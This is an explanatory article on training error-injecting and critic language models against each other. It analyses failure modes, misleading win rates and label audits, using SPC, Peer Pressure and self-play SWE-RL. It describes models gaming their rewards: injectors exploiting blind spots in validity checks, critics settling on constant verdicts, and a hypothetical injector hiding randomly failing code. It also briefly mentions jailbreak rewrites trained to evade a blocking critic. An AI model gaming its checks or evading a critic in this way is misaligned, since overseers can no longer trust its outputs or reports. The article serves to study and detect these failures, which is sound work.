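# Detecting instability when error injectors and critics are trained against each other

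## How the training loop works and how it fails

A critic is a language model that checks a piece of work, such as a math solution or a code change, for flaws. Some critics also locate the flaw. Developers use critics to check other models' output, help human reviewers, and supply the score in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely. A critic can be trained against a second model, the injector, which inserts a flaw into correct work. The critic is rewarded for catching the flaw, and the injector is rewarded when the critic misses it. If training goes well, both models improve, and each makes the other's task steadily harder.

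Training can fail if the injector settles on one kind of flaw, the two models cycle through the same strategies without making progress, or the critic learns this one injector's habits and little else. Because each side's score depends on how good the other is, any of these failures can occur without showing up in the scores. Detecting them requires outside measurements, and choosing the right ones requires some knowledge of how the loop works.

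### Why researchers insert errors on purpose

Grading a critic requires knowing the right verdict. With a natural error, one that a person or model made while trying to do the work correctly, somebody has to find the error first. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulties for mathematical reasoning: annotators need expertise, their labels become outdated as newer models make different mistakes, and a single step often has no definite answer to check it against.

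Inserting errors deliberately removes most of the need for experts to check the critic's judgments. For example, in a correct solution, three shirts at $12 each cost $36, and a $10 voucher reduces the bill to $26. An injector might rewrite the second step to apply the voucher to every shirt, which makes the bill $6. The people running the training know that the new step is wrong because they know what it replaced, so they can score a loss for the critic if it approves the step.

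For CriticGPT, OpenAI's code-reviewing model, human contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). These descriptions let them easily tell when a critique had caught the inserted bug (OpenAI, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4*, 2024). McAleese and colleagues warned that inserted bugs differ a good deal from the errors models make unprompted, and they left training a model to insert bugs to future work.

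### One round of the game

In each round, the injector receives correct work and returns an altered version. A validity check that does not involve the critic then decides whether the alteration really is an error. Without this check, the injector would earn reward whenever the critic found no error. The easiest way to earn that reward is to return work that contains no errors, so the injector would soon stop inserting them.

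The critic then receives the valid errors along with clean items, which contain no flaw. Without clean items, a critic could get a perfect record by calling everything flawed. The critic judges each item, and the training code computes the rewards and updates one or both models before the next round. The researchers periodically save a copy of each model, called a checkpoint.

Suppose the injector makes 100 attempts, 80 of them pass the validity check, and the critic misses 20 of those 80. The evasion rate, meaning the share of valid inserted errors that a given critic misses, is 20/80, or 25%. Suppose the critic also sees 40 clean items and wrongly flags 4. Its accuracy is then 75% on flawed items and 90% on clean ones, and its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 82.5%. The in-loop win rate, which is how often one side beats the current version of the other during training, depends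 on how invalid attempts are counted. The injector's win rate is 25% if only valid errors count as games, and 20% if invalid attempts count as losses.

Several groups have built versions of this loop. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator corrupts correct reasoning steps, and a reward model labels each step correct or incorrect. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of weights for both roles, with different prompts, and alternates the updates. Its injector writes a whole wrong solution, and the validity check compares the final answer with the reference answer.

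### A critic for mathematics: SPC

SPC (Self-Play Critic) judges single steps of mathematical solutions. Chen and colleagues started both the injector, which they call a "sneaky generator", and the critic from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Before play, they trained the injector to imitate about 13,000 conversions of correct steps into incorrect ones, and they trained the critic on about 21,800 short critiques. Both sets drew on PRM800K, a collection of solution steps that people had marked right or wrong. During play, the injector picks one of five fixed error types (logical error, calculation error, misunderstood condition, wrong rule or formula, wrong approach) and rewrites the step accordingly.

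The validity check uses a solver, the model that wrote the original solution, to finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair enters the game only if the solver reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered step. This rule favors fatal errors, because it excludes any real error that the solver recovers from even once.

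When the critic catches a valid error, it gets +1 and the injector gets −1; when it misses one, the signs are reversed. An invalid insertion also counts as a loss for the injector. When Chen and colleagues trained the injector without examples of invalid insertions, the share of its attempts that defeated the solver fell from 21.5% before any games to 12.1%.

The models play a batch of games and then train offline on the stored results. The first round gave the critic about 6,400 examples, mixing the injector's valid errors with correct steps from correct solutions. The injector got 6,000, split equally among invalid insertions, valid errors that the critic caught, and valid errors that it missed. A penalty on drift keeps each model close to its starting point.

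### A critic for code review: Peer Pressure

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) moved the game to software security, with a population of four injectors (called Red) and another of four critics (Blue). Each member is a small set of extra weights added to a shared 7-billion-parameter model, whose own weights stay fixed. In a second version, built on a 9-billion-parameter model, the critic searches a whole code repository and must also locate the flaw.

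An injector receives code from a real application, a routine development task, and a place in the code where the researchers have confirmed that a known class of security weakness is possible. It returns a change to the code. The validity check runs that change in an isolated container. The program must build, pass its tests and complete the task, and a prepared exploit must succeed against it. If any of these conditions is not met, the injector receives no reward. About 30% of assignments are clean, meaning the injector must write a working change on which every exploit fails. Because the same models write both the flawed and the clean items, recognising machine-written edits does not help a critic tell them apart.

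Each injector receives a graded reward for a valid change. Four critics, temporarily frozen, each assign a confidence to the true label, and the reward is one minus their average confidence. In an example from Pahwa and colleagues, confidences of 0.81, 0.62, 0.74 and 0.55 average 0.68, so the injector's reward is 0.32. For a second injector with the same assignment, the critics' average confidence is 0.32, so the reward is 0.68. Training credits each injector with its reward minus the other's, −0.36 for the first and +0.36 for the second, which cancels out the difficulty of the assignment.

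Then the critics review the stored change. Flawed items outnumber clean ones by seven to three, so a critic that flagged everything would be right 70% of the time. To remove the incentive to do this, the reward weights each item by the inverse of its class's share. The critic therefore maximises balanced accuracy, minus a penalty for false alarms. Flagging everything scores 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as guessing.

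A run lasts 1,000 rounds. Every 50 rounds, a tournament replaces the weakest member of each population with an altered copy of one survivor or a blend of two. The fitness score depends on both a member's results and how much it differs from its nearest peer, so near-duplicates are more likely to be removed.

### Five ways to fail

According to Pahwa and colleagues, a single injector-critic pair "collapses onto one strategy", and both sides then stop learning. The tournament is meant to prevent this. An injector collapses when it produces only one or a few kinds of flaw, and a reward based only on evading the critic encourages this. Suppose five flaw types evade the current critic 40%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. An injector that uses them equally evades the critic 24% of the time, while one that uses only the best type does so 40% of the time. Against any fixed critic, the best single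 type does at least as well as any mixture, so this reward never favours variety. The critic then trains on only a few kinds of flaw, and its weaknesses on other kinds go untested.

Zou and colleagues argue that an injector trained against a weak evaluator can fool it with superficial changes, so the injector's errors come to follow similar patterns. In the code-review system, 1 in 12 runs collapsed with the tournament, and 5 in 12 collapsed after the researchers removed both the evictions and the bonus for being different. These counts include collapsed critics and unstable updates as well as collapsed injectors, so they are stronger evidence about collapse in general than about injector collapse.

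Critics also collapse, giving the same verdict for every item. Pahwa and colleagues treat a critic as collapsed if it accepts more than 95% or fewer than 5% of items over the last 100 training steps. This happens when a constant verdict earns more reward than trying to tell items apart. They found that the scoring in their earlier experiment, which changed the models' prompts but not their weights, made this possible. The critic earned two points for catching a flaw and one for accepting a clean change. Over 36 rounds, 20 of them with flaws, it scored 34 points, but rejecting everything would have scored 40. The critic happened not to find that policy.

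Cycling occurs when earlier strategies return because each side has forgotten how to counter them. For example, the injector may favour calculation errors until the critic learns to check the arithmetic. The injector then switches to errors that misread a problem's conditions, and the critic learns to catch those. By then the critic's training contains few calculation errors, so it gets worse at spotting them and the injector can succeed with them again. At every stage, one side or the other is improving against its current opponent.

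Researchers in competitive coevolution, who evolve two populations of programs or strategies against each other, have described this problem for decades. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) compares it to endless rock-paper-scissors, with continual progress in the short term and none in the long term, and notes that it is more likely when strategies beat one another in a circle. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists forgetting, in which a player loses its ability to beat some opponent as it evolves, as a separate fault. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes populations that repeatedly adopt the same limited set of solutions, so they appear to compete but do not improve. How readily large language models cycle is a separate empirical question, which SPC's two rounds were too few to settle.

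The critic can overfit to the injector, improving on inserted errors but not on natural ones, even when the injector's errors stay varied and neither model forgets anything. The critic is rewarded only for separating the injector's flaws from clean items, so it can rely on any feature that distinguishes them, including phrasing. *ATGen* (2025), which trains a model to write software tests by playing it against a generator of buggy code, raises this concern about directly asking a model for code that passes a given test but is still wrong. Training on such code could teach the detector to find artificial flaws instead of realistic ones. SPC is more exposed to this problem than the code-review system because its solvers write the clean steps and its injector writes the flawed ones, so a difference in style could in principle be enough to tell them apart. Having the same author write both kinds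 of item removes that shortcut, though the critic may still learn only the kinds of flaw that this author produces.

In a stall, one side gets so far ahead of the other that the learning signal disappears. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* calls a dominant population an "unhittable target" for its competitors. The coevolution literature also calls this disengagement, and *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* includes the opposite case, where opponents are so weak that a player has no reason to adapt.

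Suppose the injector gets a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training acts on the difference between each reward and the average reward. If the injector wins a share *w* of its games, the variance of its rewards is 4*w*(1 − *w*), which is 1 in an even match, 0.19 when the injector wins one game in twenty, and 0 when it never wins. An injector that always loses gets −1 whatever it tries, so it cannot learn which attempt came closest. Chen and colleagues suspected such an imbalance when their critic got worse in a second round against an outmatched injector.

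Graded rewards help because a near miss earns more than an attempt that is far off. The validity check can still remove the training signal. In the code-review system, two injectors share each assignment, and if both fail the check, both earn zero, which leaves no difference between them to learn from. At the measured pass rate of 70%, this wastes at least 0.3², or 9%, of assignments. At a pass rate of 25%, which Pahwa and colleagues treat as the minimum for starting training, it would waste at least 56%. They also point out that a stall can look like success because the critic's reward keeps rising after the injector has stopped improving.

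### Corrupted labels

All of this assumes the labels are right. If the validity check accepts harmless changes as errors, or if some clean items contain real flaws, the readings can look like those of any of the five failures.

Errors in the validity check can look like other training failures. If the check regularly accepts one kind of harmless edit as an error, the critic correctly clears the edit, the training code records a miss, and the injector learns to produce little else, which looks like ordinary injector collapse. Training then pushes the critic to flag that edit, it starts flagging the same edit in clean items, the reward pushes it back, and its verdicts swing back and forth as they would in a cycle. With enough noise in the labels, a constant verdict may do as well as a careful one. A critic may also learn the quirks of the validity check, in which case it improves only on inserted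 errors. If 10% of the supposedly valid errors are harmless, a perfect critic's evasion rate will stay at 10%, which looks like a stall.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Pahwa and colleagues compared their exploit test with a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, on 600 changes. The analyser flagged 35 of the 191 changes on which no exploit worked and missed 19 of the 409 on which one did. Running the code avoids those errors, but the exploits test only for the types of weakness on the researchers' list. A hand audit of 60 supposedly clean changes found two that arguably weakened the program. SPC's check measures only whether the solver can still finish the problem, so a correct but confusing step that makes the solver fail every time goes into the training data as an error.

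## Why win rates inside the loop mislead

Even when every label is right, an in-loop win rate compares two models that are both changing, so the rate alone cannot show whether either has improved. Two siblings who play chess only with each other may split their games evenly for years, whether they have become strong players or are still beginners. Similarly, an injector may keep evading the current critic 14% of the time whether both models have improved or neither has.

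### One win rate, three different runs

A small model makes the problem exact. Give the injector a skill *a* and the critic a skill *b*, and suppose that the evasion rate *e* depends only on the gap between them:

logit(*e*) = *a* − *b*, where logit(*e*) = ln(*e* / (1 − *e*))

The logit maps rates between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. Equal skills give an evasion rate of 50%, and a rate of 14% means that the critic is ahead by 1.82 on the logit scale. If both skills rise by the same amount, the gap stays at 1.82 and the rate stays at 14%, so we can't tell from in-loop win rates, however many we collect, whether the models are improving. We also can't tell which model caused a change in the rate. If evasion rises from 14% to 25%, the gap has narrowed by 0.72, but the injector may have improved by that much, the critic may have worsened by that much, or both may have changed.

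Three invented runs each last four rounds, with 14% evasion in every round. In the improving run, the injector's and the critic's skills both rise by 0.5 per round. In the idle run, neither skill changes. In the circling run, the injector uses calculation errors in round 1, misread conditions in round 2, wrong formulas in round 3 and calculation errors again in round 4. The critic learns to catch each new type before the round ends but forgets the others, so it misses 14% of the type it has just trained on and 50% of any other.

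The formula does not fit the circling run, because a critic's strength there depends on which injector it is paired with. The formula needs an extra term for the pairing, which is 0 if the critic was just trained on the injector's flaw type and 1.82 if not. The 1.82 cancels the critic's lead, which gives the 50%.

| Match | Improving run | Idle run | Circling run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector and critic from the same round | 14% | 14% | 14% |
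| Round-2 injector against round-1 critic | 21% | 14% | 50% |
| Round-3 injector against round-1 critic | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| Round-4 injector against round-1 critic | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Round-1 injector against round-4 critic | 4% | 14% | 14% |

Only the top row appears in the training logs. Matches against old checkpoints distinguish the runs, but one old checkpoint may not be enough. By round 4 the circling injector has returned to injecting calculation errors, so when the first and last checkpoints play each other, the win rate is 14% in both pairings, exactly as in the idle run. Detecting the circling requires matches against the checkpoints in between.

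### SPC's second round

In Chen and colleagues' SPC experiments, the injector improved while its in-loop win rate fell. Sneaky-0 and Critic-0 are the injector and critic before any games, and Sneaky-1 and Critic-1 are the same models after one round. Against Critic-0, the share of the injector's valid errors that evaded detection rose from 20.6% for Sneaky-0 to 32.5% for Sneaky-1. But the in-loop rate fell from 20.6% to 13.2%, because Sneaky-1 played Critic-1, and the critic had improved more than the injector. In the units of the formula, the injector gained 0.62 and the critic gained 1.15.

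Part of the critic's gain came from flagging steps more readily. On held-out steps from PRM800K, Critic-1 caught 86.1% of wrong steps, up from 74.2%, but cleared only 59.4% of correct steps, down from 67.8%. An evasion rate excludes clean items, so it does not reflect this increase in false alarms.

Whether the injector kept improving also depends on the measure. After the second round, it evaded Critic-0 with 30.3% of its valid errors, slightly less than Sneaky-1 had. But over the two rounds, the share of its attempts that defeated the solver, and so counted as valid, rose from 21.5% to 33.6%. The share of all attempts that were both valid and missed by Critic-0, which is the product of the two rates, rose from 4.4% to 10.2%.

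Chen and colleagues tried two ways of running that second round. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps from ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions whose steps people have marked right or wrong. The first round had raised the critic's accuracy from 70.8% to 76.8%. In one version of the second round, Sneaky-1 played Critic-1, and they trained the critic on the new games and the first round's data. Accuracy fell to 72.0%, which wiped out most of the earlier gain. In the other version, Sneaky-1 played the older Critic-0 and won 32.5% of the time. They then trained Critic-0 on the data from both rounds, and the resulting critic scored 77.7%.

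Chen and colleagues tentatively explain the drop in two ways. They write that it was "possibly due to overfitting", and that so unbalanced a game "might prevent the critic from learning new knowledge". The second explanation cannot account for the result alone, because a game that taught the critic nothing would have left it near 76.8%. To lose 4.8 points, the critic must have picked up something harmful or forgotten something useful.

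A lopsided game could cause overfitting through the make-up of the training data. Half of the critic's examples are verdicts it got right and half are verdicts it got wrong. Out of 1,000 valid errors, Critic-0 would miss 325 and Critic-1 would miss 132, so games against Critic-1 supply far fewer distinct mistakes for the second half. One possibility is that the critic trained too hard on this small set of mistakes.

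The two versions also differ in more than win rate. The successful one trained Critic-0, while the failed one appears to have continued from Critic-1, which had already trained on the first round's data and would have trained on it again. A cleaner test would start both versions from the same critic and give them equal amounts of data. The successful version also beat Critic-1 by only 0.9 points, with no repeated training runs to show how much such scores vary by chance.

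The drop is also not evidence of cycling, because two rounds allow at most one return to an earlier strategy, and one return is not enough to tell a cycle from a single lapse.

### A flat curve in the code-review system

In the code-review system, Pahwa and colleagues found that the injectors evaded the current critics at an average rate of 0.14, with a total drift of −0.005 over the run. Each point on this in-loop curve is based on 100 attempts, so its margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The researchers call this flat band "the signature of two-sided adaptation", but the band alone is equally consistent with the idle run and the circling run.

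The evidence that the injectors and critics adapted comes from testing them against their initial opponents. Against the initial critics, the injectors' evasion rate rose from 0.19 to 0.37. Against the initial injectors, the critics' balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 89%. Pahwa and colleagues saw the same contrast between initial and current opponents when they applied their method to jailbreaks, where the injector rewrites harmful requests and the critic decides whether to block them. The injector's success against the initial critic rose from 0.14 to 0.41, while its success against the current critic averaged 0.11 and showed no significant trend.

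An inconsistency in the reporting weakens the code result. Pahwa and colleagues report the rise from 0.19 to 0.37 for the run in which both sides trained, but their list of control experiments gives the same two figures for a run in which only the injectors trained, against frozen critics. If the figures belong to the control, they show that an injector can learn to beat a frozen critic, but they are little evidence about what happens when both sides train.

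Matches between saved checkpoints from the two-sided run support the same conclusion. Late injectors evaded early critics 38% of the time, early injectors evaded late critics 5% of the time, and the rate stayed near 14% when both came from the same period. The skill formula fits these averages well. From the 14% and 38% rates, it predicts 4% for early injectors against late critics.

The 14% figure is also ambiguous. Pahwa and colleagues define it as evasions as a share of all attempts in one place and as a share of verified flaws in another. With a 70% pass rate, 14% of all attempts would be 20% of the valid ones. If the share is of all attempts, the curve can also rise because more of the injector's code builds and runs, even if its flaws are no harder to spot.

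The warning that the critic's reward keeps rising after the injector stalls follows from the same arithmetic. If the injector's skill stays fixed while the critic's rises by 0.5 per round, evasion falls from 14% to 9%, 6% and then 4%, and the critic's win rate on flawed items climbs from 86% to 96%. In the run where both improve, the critic gains just as much skill, but its win rate stays at 86%. Anyone choosing between the two runs by the critic's win rate would pick the one with the stalled injector.

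When Pahwa and colleagues trained critics against an injector that never updated, the critics reached 60.8% balanced accuracy on unfamiliar applications, compared with 64.8% for critics trained against adapting injectors. The supervised model that training started from had scored 59.3%. Pahwa and colleagues therefore judge progress against earlier checkpoints and an outside attacker, neither of which depends on how well the current injector is working.

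### What the win rate is good for

The in-loop win rate does measure how evenly matched the current models are, which affects how much they can learn, as the variance formula for wins and losses showed. Many training methods compare several attempts at one task and favour those that score above the group's average, so a model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail.

The chance that a group of *G* independent attempts, each with success probability *p*, contains both successes and failures is 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*. With four attempts, that is 88% at a success rate of 50%, 45% at 14%, and 8% at 2%. A game with a 14% success rate is less efficient than an even one, but still useful.

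*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of training signal in a related game, where an injector breaks working code and a second model tries to repair it. The repair model made four attempts at each of 63 tasks. It failed every attempt on 47 tasks and succeeded every time on 3, so only 13 tasks, or 21%, gave it anything to learn from. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four tries, so those 17 were hard but not impossible.

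The average win rate can hide this kind of loss. A model that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half has a balanced average of 50% but no mixed groups, so the share of mixed groups is worth logging alongside the win rate.

Critics lose signal in the same way when the reward depends only on whether their answer is right or wrong. Pahwa and colleagues calculate that two critics with 73% accuracy would tie on 61% of items (0.73² + 0.27²), and those ties leave no difference in reward to train on. They reward critics according to confidence partly to break these ties.

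No single win rate marks the point where a game becomes too lopsided. SPC's critic got worse after games in which the injector won 13.2% of the time, while the code-review critics kept improving when their injectors won about 14% of the time. The code-review system's graded rewards may explain some of this difference.

### Rewarding the injector for a target win rate

If lopsided games waste training, an obvious remedy is to reward the injector for keeping its opponent at a chosen success rate. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with one model in two roles. The injector plants a bug in a real code repository, and the solver usually makes eight attempts to repair it. A failed repair is the counterpart of an evasion, since there is no critic.

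Let *s* be the share of attempts that repair the bug. The injector's reward is then:

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks
- −*α* if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + *α*)*s* for anything in between

Wei and colleagues set *α* to 0.8. The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts, 0.1 for one it repairs four times, and −0.8 for one it always or never repairs.

The highest reward goes to one repair in eight, but aiming for exactly that is risky. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success, all eight fail 34% of the time and the injector gets −0.8. For a valid bug with repair probability *p*, the expected reward is

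*R*(*p*) = 1 − (1 + *α*)[*p* + (1 − *p*)^8]

The expected reward peaks where 8(1 − *p*)^7 = 1, at a repair probability of about 0.26, whatever the value of *α*. Wei and colleagues put the best target at "around 0.2". The difference hardly matters because the curve is flat near its top, with an expected reward of 0.34 at 0.2 and 0.37 at 0.26.

At that target, the injector wins about three games in four, far more than the injectors in SPC or the code-review system did. These numbers are not directly comparable, because a critic can be right about half the time by guessing, but a solver that guesses will almost never repair anything.

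The target made little difference. Wei and colleagues compared it with a simpler reward that ignored the solver, giving 1 to a bug that passed the validity checks and −1 to one that failed. On 1,231 real repair tasks, the version with the target did only slightly better. They suspect that the solve rate is too noisy, and that the injector cannot learn from a single number what makes a bug hard.

Other comparisons suggest that training both roles together mattered more. Training only the injector made the model worse at repairs, and training only the solver on bugs saved from earlier self-play gave worse results than training both. But the two roles share weights, so the injector changes as the solver learns, even if the injector's reward ignores the solve rate. A system with separate models might need the target more.

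It is also uncertain how much the whole method helps. Wei and colleagues report a gain of 7.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. Liang and colleagues implemented the method themselves with a different model, and two rounds of self-play raised the score on the same benchmark from 28.2% to 29.1%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between evaluation runs.

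Even a solve rate that stays on target does not prove that the solver is learning. Wei and colleagues describe, as a theoretical possibility, an injector that adds code which fails at random with the probability that maximizes the injector's reward, then scrambles the rest of the program so that the solver cannot find the added code. The injector would earn that reward indefinitely while the solver learned nothing.

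A less extreme injector could adjust the difficulty of one narrow kind of task. In one example, a solver struggles with long multiplication, so the injector keeps lengthening the numbers as the solver improves. The solve rate holds steady while both models improve, but only at long multiplication. Matches against old checkpoints would also look healthy, because the late injector's longer problems would defeat an early solver more often, and a late solver would find the early problems easy.

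## Checking labels and watching for early alarms

Every measurement of the game, including matches between checkpoints, counts an evasion whenever the critic passes an item labelled as flawed. If the label is wrong, the critic was right to pass the item and the evasion is false. Label audits therefore have to come before interpreting any other measurement. They also have to continue throughout training, because the injector changes every round and may find new edits that the validity check wrongly accepts.

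### What harmless insertions do to the evasion rate

Suppose that 15% of the insertions that pass the validity check are harmless. The critic correctly passes 95% of those, and it misses 10% of the real flaws. The training code counts both as evasions, so the measured evasion rate is

0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.23

The true evasion rate is 10%, and harmless edits account for 63% of the recorded evasions. Training also rewards the injector more often for harmless edits, because those that get past the check evade the critic 95% of the time, compared with 10% for real flaws. If training doubles harmless edits to 30% of those that pass the check, measured evasion climbs to 35.5%. The injector then appears in the log to be improving fast, although the critic catches real flaws exactly as well as before.

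If *E* is the measured evasion rate, *h* the harmless share and *c* the share of harmless edits that the critic passes, the true miss rate is

*m* = (*E* − *hc*) / (1 − *h*)

This correction is very sensitive to *h*. Reading 200 randomly chosen insertions estimates a harmless share of 15% only to within about 5 points. The formula gives a true miss rate of 15% if *h* is 10%, and 5% if *h* is 20%.

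Reading only the recorded evasions works better. Out of 100 evasions, a reader should find about 63 harmless edits, give or take 9 or 10, which puts the true miss rate between about 8% and 12%. The caught items need little reading in this example because only 1% of them are harmless.

### Auditing by execution

For code, the most direct way to check a label is to run the program. In the 600-change comparison described earlier, the static analyser that Pahwa and colleagues tested agreed with working exploits on 91% of the changes. But each method labelled about 70% of the changes vulnerable, so they would have agreed on 57.6% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, was 0.79.

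The analyser wrongly flagged 18.3% of the changes that no exploit could trigger but missed only 4.6% of those that an exploit could trigger. If the analyser had decided the rewards, 8.2% of the changes it flagged would have earned credit without a working exploit.

That 8.2% depends on how often the injector succeeds. In the audit, exploits worked on 68% of the changes, but in SPC only 21.5% of the injector's attempts were valid before any games. At that rate, with the same analyser error rates, 41% of the accepted insertions would be harmless. A check that is good enough once the injector is skilled may therefore be useless early in training.

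The incentive to produce fake flaws was weaker in this audit than in the worked example. The injectors averaged an evasion score of 0.21 on changes that only the analyser flagged, compared with 0.34 on changes with a working exploit. However, these injectors had trained on rewards from real exploits. Pahwa and colleagues did not train any against the analyser, so nobody knows how far the 8.2% would have grown if they had.

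Running tests can also show whether every part of an inserted bug matters. Wei and colleagues take a bug that spans several files, restore one file at a time, and rerun the tests. If restoring a file doesn't make at least one failing test pass, they reject the bug. This stops the injector from padding a small bug with irrelevant edits.

Tests and exploits detect only the behaviour they exercise, so the code-review system's check misses flaws that need several steps or build up over several commits. Items with such flaws can be labelled clean, and a critic that finds one is then wrongly scored as raising a false alarm.

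A check that compares only two runs can miss random behaviour. If a program prints one of two values with equal probability, two runs will agree half the time, and the program will appear stable. Five runs would all agree only 1 time in 16.

### Auditing by solver success

A step in a mathematical solution can't be executed, so SPC tests whether a solver can still finish the problem from that step. The check's accuracy depends on how many tries the solver gets. Suppose 500 of 1,000 attempted insertions are correct but confusing steps, from which the solver reaches the right answer half the time. With four tries per step, the solver would fail every time on about 31 of them, and the check would wrongly accept those steps as errors. At SPC's initial pass rate, 215 of the 1,000 attempts would pass, so about 15% of the accepted insertions would be correct steps. With eight tries, only about 2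 of the 500 correct steps would pass.

More tries also exclude more real errors. If the solver recovers from an error one time in ten, the error passes the check 66% of the time with four tries and 43% with eight. More tries don't help when a correct step misleads this solver every time. An audit can rerun a sample with a stronger solver, but when that solver succeeds, it may have recovered from a real error, so a disagreement between solvers is a reason to read the item but doesn't settle the label.

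Agreement among a model's own answers is a poor substitute for either check. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains a questioner and a solver on video questions whose answers come from running code. Majority vote would have given the wrong label for 52.5% of 7,420 groups of solver answers.

Label quality can also change during training. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge on pairs of responses, one of which the system labels as better. One of its labelling rules assumes that splitting a task into subtasks gives the better response. An independent evaluator agreed only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration, and less than half the time in each of the first three. The rule became reliable once the solver could handle the subtasks. Developers who audited the labels only once would have rejected a rule that later worked if they checked at the start, or missed three iterations of mostly inverted labels if they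 checked at the end.

### Auditing by blind reading

Human readers can check labels for any kind of material. Auditors mix accepted insertions with clean items, hide the labels and the critic's verdicts, and ask a reader whether each item contains an error and where. After recording the answer, they show the reader the original version and ask again. The first answer indicates how hard the flaw is to see, and the second is the better label.

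The second question is necessary because training rewards the injector for flaws that are easy to overlook. In the worked example, about 37 of the 100 recorded evasions contain real flaws. A reader who overlooks a fifth of those will count about 70 harmless edits instead of 63, and the audit will understate the true miss rate. Even with the original in view, readers may disagree about whether a step is wrong or merely awkward, so a second reader should judge part of the sample. The main limit is cost, which is another reason to concentrate on recorded evasions.

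### How much label noise training can tolerate

Experiments on fixed sets of tasks have had mixed results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every result for all of the model's attempts at a task. Late in training, scores stayed within about 1 point of those from training with uncorrupted results at noise rates up to 20%, but the uncertainty was larger than that difference. At 20% noise, the 95% interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

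Inverting every result in a group exactly reverses the training signal *A* for that group. If this happens with probability *p*, the average signal is (1 − 2*p*)*A*, which is weaker than *A* but points in the same direction if *p* is below one half. Corrupting each attempt separately did more damage, although most of those comparisons rest on one or two runs.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used less random errors, replacing correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, corrupting 30% of the labels did little harm. Qwen models tolerated 70% corruption on mathematics and science, but their performance on graph problems fell at 50%, as did that of Llama models. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports signs of collapse after 400 steps on a hard mathematics benchmark. Five variants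 of the training algorithm did not help.

The mildest of these results is the least informative about injectors, because Plesner and colleagues redraw the noise each time a task comes up. They point out that this doesn't model persistent blind spots in a verifier. A validity check that always accepts the same harmless edit has such a blind spot, and the injector earns reward for finding it. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model that predicted the test results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They did only one run with each of those verifiers.

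*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes noise with two rates, the chance that a good answer gets no reward and the chance that a bad answer gets one. Subtracting both from 1 gives Youden's index, and the theory predicts that learning continues as long as the index is above zero. The analyser in the code-review audit would score 1 − 0.046 − 0.183 = 0.77, well above zero. But the theory assumes a fixed set of tasks, while in an injector-critic game wrong labels also change what the injector produces next.

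### Self-play with and without a validity gate

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested label quality inside such a loop, using one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python function and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. A validity gate admits the task to the training pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every response in a readable format enters the pool.

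They also varied the rewards. The solver earns reward either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its own other answers. When agreement is rewarded, the solver answers each task 16 times, and an answer shared by 12 of the 16 earns 12/16. The proposer earns more when the solver fails to match either the real output or the output that the proposer claimed, depending on the setup. The table shows accuracy on held-out output-prediction tasks. The model scored about 0.14 before training.

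| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate on | Gate off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Real output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Claimed output | Real output | not run | 0.006 |
| Claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 |

The solver learned in every run with the gate, and its accuracy fell almost to zero in every run without it. The collapse took two forms. In one, solvers rewarded for self-agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Pu and colleagues tracked this with the gap between the self-agreement reward and true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps, so the solver was earning nearly full reward while getting nearly everything wrong.

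Solvers rewarded for predicting the real output failed because the pool filled with programs that had no stable output. Some programs depended on Python's random ordering of certain data, and others on how the computer displays decimals or on side effects, so a correct prediction could count as wrong.

Giving the proposer access to the real output sped up the first kind of collapse. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to converge. Giving one role correct information therefore doesn't make up for a bad reward in the other.

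A repeat of the experiment used a tiny invented language whose programs always give a single integer. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for self-agreement fell from a baseline of 0.53 to 0.38 and 0.18, but those rewarded for matching the real output stayed near the baseline, at 0.50 and 0.58. The claim that no reward can replace the gate therefore holds only where programs can be ambiguous. The benefit of the gate is also less certain in this language, because gated runs scored 0.60 to 0.63 and the margin of error, with 150 test items per run, is about 8 points.

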